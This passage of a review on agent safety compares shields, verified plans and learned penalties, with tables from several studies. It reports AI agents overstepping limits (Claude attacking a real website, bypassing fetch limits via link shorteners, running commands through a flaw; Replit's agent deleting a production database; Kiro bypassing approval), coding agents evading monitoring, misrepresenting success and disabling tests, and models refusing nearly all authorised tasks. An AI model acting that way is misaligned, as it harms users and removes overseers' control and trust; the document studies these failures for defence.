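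On 1,044 difficult tasks, Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the best planner, failing to produce a working plan for only 0.4% of tasks, but more than 28% of its plans were dangerous. GPT-5 was the safest model overall, and 81% of its working plans avoided every danger. The researchers selected these tasks for being hard for a group of seven models, so the rates are not typical of all tasks. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

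To separate safety from planning ability, the researchers also simulated plans that would not work. Before each action, their program made the action's preconditions true, then recorded whether the action triggered a danger. Across 18 open-weight models with 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, the share of plans that worked ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, but the share that avoided danger ranged only from 38% to 57%. The share of plans that both worked and were safe was close to the product of these two rates. Larger open-weight models therefore completed more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans worked.

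The models had particular trouble avoiding damage to surrounding objects or the environment, as in the vase example. In the full set of 12,279 tasks, at least one of seven models wrote an unsafe plan for 74% of the tasks with this danger, compared with 65% of the tasks that endangered people. Tasks were also harder to complete safely when the safe plan needed more steps than the dangerous one, for example when an agent has to back up a folder before deleting it.

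## What happens to hybrid systems in new situations

A shield or a verified plan guarantees that an agent will follow a rule, but only if the formal description of the world is right. A learned penalty similarly depends on the experience it was learned from. The table shows five ways each can fail when the disk agent meets something new. The agent must free 40 GB while either obeying a rule that a copy of the folder must always exist or acting under a learned penalty for losing data.

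| Failure | With the written rule | With the learned penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The harm has no fluent | A website loads pictures from the folder. No fluent describes the website, so the planner accepts a plan that breaks it. | The agent's observations leave out the website too, so harmful and harmless deletions look the same. |
| The action model is wrong | The backup tool skips very large files, but the model says it copies everything. | The agent learned from folders without such files, so it predicts no loss. |
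| A fluent has the wrong value | The tool reports success before it finishes writing, so *backed-up* becomes true too early. | The agent predicts the penalty from the same false report. |
| The rules conflict | A privacy rule forbids copying the folder, and another rule requires the space by midnight. No plan satisfies every rule. | The agent breaks whichever rule has the lowest predicted penalty, which may be a poor guess if the rules never conflicted in training. |
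| The harm comes by another route | The agent replaces every file with an empty one. The folder is still on the disk, but the data are gone. | The agent learned to avoid deletions, and its penalty does not cover emptying files. |

### Harm that the model cannot represent

Designers have often written a planning model and its goal together, so they knew every fluent and could say what should happen to it. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* argues that this changes when a program learns the model from data. The person who sets the goal may not know which fluents exist or what they mean, for example how small an object must be to count as *small*. The learned model may also wrongly show that an action cannot break a vase, so the person sees no need to forbid it. People untrained in planning may expect the planner to fill such gaps with common sense.

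A learned model can also expose side effects. A model meant for general use may have a very large vocabulary that includes the vase, so a planner can try to leave the vase alone even though the goal doesn't mention it. This works only if the learning program keeps facts irrelevant to the task, and a program that builds its own fluents from images might drop the vase. The paper presents arguments but no experiments, so it leaves open whether learning programs will tend to keep such facts or drop them.

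One approach it discusses can work even when the fluent is missing. The planner produces several different plans, and the user picks one. A user who knows about the website can reject the plan that breaks it, but has to compare plans for every task.

The learned penalty used by Saisubramanian and colleagues also works less well when features are missing. They consider only damage that appears immediately after an action, so if the website fails a week after the deletion, the agent may get no feedback that connects the two.

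Some shields learn while the agent acts, but they don't necessarily learn fluents that are missing from the model. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates its estimates of how likely each outcome is, but the designer must already know all the states and which of them can follow which. Such a shield could learn that backups fail one time in fifty, but it couldn't add the website to a model that omits it.

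### Wrong action models

An action can behave differently from its documentation. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (Yin, 2026) describes a case involving an agent that trades and transfers cryptocurrency. An exchange documented one of its actions as atomic, meaning it would either cancel an order and replace it, or do neither. When the exchange rejected the replacement, it still cancelled the original, which left the user with no order. Yin's remedy is for the agent's own software to check the conditions for the replacement before it sends the request.

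Designers also simplify action models on purpose, because planning with every possible outcome is slow. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2019), in *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models*, give the example of a robot on a pavement that has a 10% chance of sliding into the street when it moves at high speed. If its model leaves out this outcome and the robot slides, it has no planned action and must stop in traffic to make a new plan. They count replanning in a dangerous place as a side effect of the simplified model.

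The method uses the full model for actions that may lead to a risky state, since adding detail once in that state would be too late. Elsewhere, it uses only the most likely outcome. The table gives averages over 100 trials, first for a planner that always uses the most likely outcome and then for the mixed model. Extra cost is relative to the best plan, and time saved is relative to planning with the full model.

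| Problem | Times replanning in a risky state | Extra cost | Planning time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| charging an electric car | 12.9 → 0 | 28% → 7% | 31% → 21% |
| one racetrack | 26.2 → 17.0 | 58% → 17% | 99.6% → 94% |
| sailing on a small grid | 51.4 → 0 | 77% → 7% | 93% → 86% |

On this racetrack, a planner that considered two outcomes for every action had 11.6 cases of risky replanning, fewer than the mixed model. The mixed model considers all outcomes only where sampled runs suggest at least a 25% chance of reaching a risky state, so it can still miss rarer dangers. Someone also has to describe the risky states in advance. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein considered penalising risky replanning instead, but this would help only if the agent searched through all the possible simplified models, which takes too much computation.

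The method deals with errors the designer introduced knowingly. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) tests an error the shield's designer had not foreseen. The test used Seaquest, a video game in which a submarine must surface before it runs out of oxygen. The shield was built for oxygen that fell by one unit per step underwater, but in the test the oxygen began to fall twice as fast once it reached a certain level.

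A fixed shield enforced the oxygen rule 100% of the time in training and 0% of the time in the test. The researchers' own shield repairs itself. When a monitor detects that an assumption has failed, it pauses the agent, and a program rewrites the assumption and computes a new shield. If the agent can no longer reach some divers safely, the program drops the requirement to reach them but keeps the oxygen rule. This shield complied 100% of the time.

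Two learners without a shield also complied 100% of the time. One had trained with constrained policy optimization (CPO) and the other with PPO-Lagrangian, both of which limit expected violations. Both had learned to be so cautious that the faster loss of oxygen made no difference, but they earned only 20 and 22 points, compared with 59 for the agent with the self-repairing shield.

Other shields account for errors in advance. The one in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) blocks any behaviour that would be unsafe in the worst case under a learned model. It permits more as the model improves, and it keeps the agent safe with high confidence both during and after training. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) describes a shield that infers hidden features of how the environment behaves and takes its uncertainty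 into account when it filters actions. It reduced violations in unfamiliar simulated settings, but it needs earlier data to learn from.

### Wrong information about the current state

An agent with a correct action model can still start from false information. Yin's agent once reported that a currency swap had failed when it had gone through. A retry then swapped another 200 USDT, a digital currency tied to the US dollar. The software now reports such an outcome as uncertain, and an agent running on its own must check the public ledger before retrying.

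Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found more serious cases in its cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the company told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. A rule against attacking real systems would not have stopped these attacks if the program enforcing it had relied on the same false statement. A learned penalty would have the same problem, because it would treat the website as simulated and the attack as harmless.

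Correct information might not have been enough to prevent offensive actions. When Anthropic edited the record of an incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still took such actions.

How a model interprets its situation also affects how well tests predict its behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved its results substantially if the description was right and worsened them if it was wrong. Tests may therefore overstate failure rates in ordinary use, at least for these models.

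### Rules that conflict

An agent can always satisfy `dont-disturb` constraints by doing nothing, but not rules that require it to respond when the world changes by itself.

Georgescu and colleagues tested such a case with a simulated mine. One rule requires the pump to be on when the water is high, and another requires it to be off when there is methane, which the pump could ignite. The designer assumed that high water and methane would never occur together, but in the test they did, so any choice the agent made would break a rule.

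| System | Followed the rules in training | Followed the rules in the test | Test reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| learner with a fixed shield | 100% | 0% | −747 |
| learner with a self-repairing shield | 100% | 100% | −765 |
| CPO | 100% | 1% | −780 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 100% | 1% | −691 |
| fixed controller built from the repaired rules | 100% | 100% | −1,018 |

The fixed shield had no safe action available, so it allowed the learner's choice. The self-repairing shield changed the first rule so that it no longer required the pump to run when there was methane. Unlike in Seaquest, the learners without a shield were not usefully cautious, and what they had learned did not carry over to a combination they had never encountered.

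The test scored every system by the repaired rules. The two unshielded learners had no information that the methane rule should take priority, so the comparison puts them at a disadvantage. The last row shows that the right rules are enough for compliance, though a controller that cannot learn earns less.

The repair program chooses which rule to relax based on the rules and a record of what happened, with no measure of how bad each violation would be. In the mine it relaxed the rule against flooding and kept the rule against explosions. Most people would probably prefer that choice, but the program might make a worse one in another conflict. Penalties rank violations by how bad they are, if someone has set the penalty sizes sensibly.

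The repair also exposed a hidden assumption. Georgescu and colleagues wanted a guarantee that high water would always clear eventually, but no controller can ensure this if methane might stay in the mine forever. They therefore had to state the assumption that there would always be another methane-free period long enough for pumping.

Both tests changed how known quantities behaved, but neither introduced a new kind of object, which the shield would have had no variable to represent.

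### Harm by another route

An agent can also obey a rule and still cause damage in a way the rule does not cover. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. In other cases, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

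In Yin's hypothetical example, when the user is absent, the software checks only whether the agent has permission to transfer money. An agent that misreads "send one unit" and sends ten would still pass this check. Yin suggests adding limits on the amount and the recipient, which would catch large errors but not every small one.

Learned penalties leave similar gaps. For example, the agent that Turner and colleagues trained in SafeLife receives no penalty for an action that doesn't change how much auxiliary reward the agent can attain, no matter how much damage the action does elsewhere.

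### Instructions and enforced rules

A rule in a language model's instructions is only part of the text the model takes into account, but a program outside the model can block an action whatever the model writes. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 documented incidents, gives examples of both. A company founder told Replit's coding agent not to change anything during a freeze, but nothing outside the model enforced the freeze, and the agent deleted the company's production database.

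Amazon enforced a rule requiring two people to approve any change to its live systems. Its Kiro agent had inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the approval. The agent took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Whether an enforced rule works therefore also depends on the agent's permissions.

Wang and colleagues drew on public reports, so their counts do not show how common such failures are. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports rates from 8,600 real coding agent sessions. About 2% included a severe case of evading monitoring, and about 2% a severe case of misrepresenting success. Some agents merged code without authorisation. Others reasoned that they shouldn't disable a test and then disabled it.

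Yin's software enforces seven rules outside the model:

1. It shows the exact transaction and requires confirmation before it can sign anything.
2. It checks the balance on the ledger just before signing.
3. It does not report a failure when the outcome is merely unknown.
4. It does not report success until it finds the transaction on the ledger.
5. It limits what each caller may do.
6. It allows a retry only after confirming that the first attempt had no effect.
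7. It ignores repeated deliveries of the same request within 30 seconds.

Yin proves that, under these rules, a session either has no effect or carries out exactly the transaction that the software showed, and only once. The proof assumes that the code is correct, but at one point the code had a bug. Some programs sent the answer "false" as text, and the software treated any text as true, so unconfirmed transactions went through.

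The benefit of the rules varied greatly between models in Yin's test, which used 60 prompts designed to cause errors. The table shows the share of prompts that each model handled correctly.

| Model | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10.2% | 81.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7-highspeed | 10.0% | 86.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 60.0% |

The gain was about 74 percentage points for the first two models and about 3 for Gemini. Even without the rules, Gemini declined to move money on 46 of the 60 prompts, and a refusal counted as correct whenever the request should not have succeeded. Yin concludes that testing a single model gives little evidence of how much a safety layer helps.

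The test without the rules recorded only whether the model's first response tried to move money. It did not run the tool or give the model a chance to reconsider. Switching off the second or fourth rule changed the results by less than 4 points in the models with full results, partly because the agents could also check balances themselves. Yin tested the other five rules separately, with code written for the purpose. For each rule, all 20 cases were handled with the rule on and at most 8 with it off.

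### What each response costs

The most cautious response to something unfamiliar is to treat it as irreversible, as Waghmare and Sufi do with unrecognised tools. The agent then needs approval for every call to such a tool until someone classifies it. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay of ordinary runs, asking for approval only before writes still produced about 1.6 requests per run.

Asking a person also works only if someone is available. In Yin's system, an agent bought currency on a regular schedule while the user was away. Of 87 runs, 32% succeeded, 32% ended with the agent asking the user to decide, 24% ended in an error and 11% in a safety stop. No run made the same purchase twice. Yin had no comparison group, so it is unclear how many of the interruptions were necessary. The agent also has to ask before it acts. Wang and colleagues describe an incident in which a coding agent deleted a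 production database and its backups in about nine seconds.

Abstaining means holding back the next action until a missing condition is met. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) compared two ways of getting agents to abstain in simulated personnel and server work. One added instructions to the prompt. The other ran three checks before each tool call: whether the agent had all the required information, whether it could confirm the current state, and whether the user had authorised the action. A separate language model did the authorisation check without seeing the agent's reasoning.

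The table gives percentages with no safeguard, then with instructions, then with the outside checks.

| Model | Hazardous actions blocked | Authorised tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53 → 83 → 90 | 79 → 4 → 92 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 68 → 78 → 90 | 71 → 79 → 83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51 → 63 → 88 | 92 → 83 → 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62 → 76 → 90 | 29 → 8 → 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80 → 82 → 91 | 46 → 63 → 92 |

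Instructions made GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6 refuse nearly everything, even when the user had given explicit approval. The outside checks blocked 8% to 25% of authorised tasks across the seven models in the study, and Llama completed fewer tasks with them than with no safeguard. There were only 24 authorised tasks, so each one accounts for about 4 percentage points.

Anthropic has also accepted some lost work in its own testing. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test environment. When it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the whole task and alerts a person. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that, after the October cases, the company also cut live web access for internal evaluations. Neither account includes the number of legitimate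 tests these measures stopped.

Revising the model can sacrifice less reward. In the mine, the self-repairing shield earned almost as much reward as the fixed one. In Seaquest, it averaged 59 points, compared with 76 for a shield that had the correct oxygen model from the start, although results varied widely between runs. The agent must pause during a repair, and Georgescu and colleagues warn that repairs could become slow with large or frequently changing sets of rules. The program also applies the new rules without waiting for a person to approve them, so a bad repair could take effect before anyone reads it.

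An agent that falls back on a penalty can keep working when no plan satisfies every rule. With the learned penalty of Saisubramanian and colleagues, the slack limits how much task reward the agent can lose by doing this. They intend the method for damage that is undesirable but not catastrophic, so it is better suited to preventing a dirty rug than to preventing the loss of the only copy of something.
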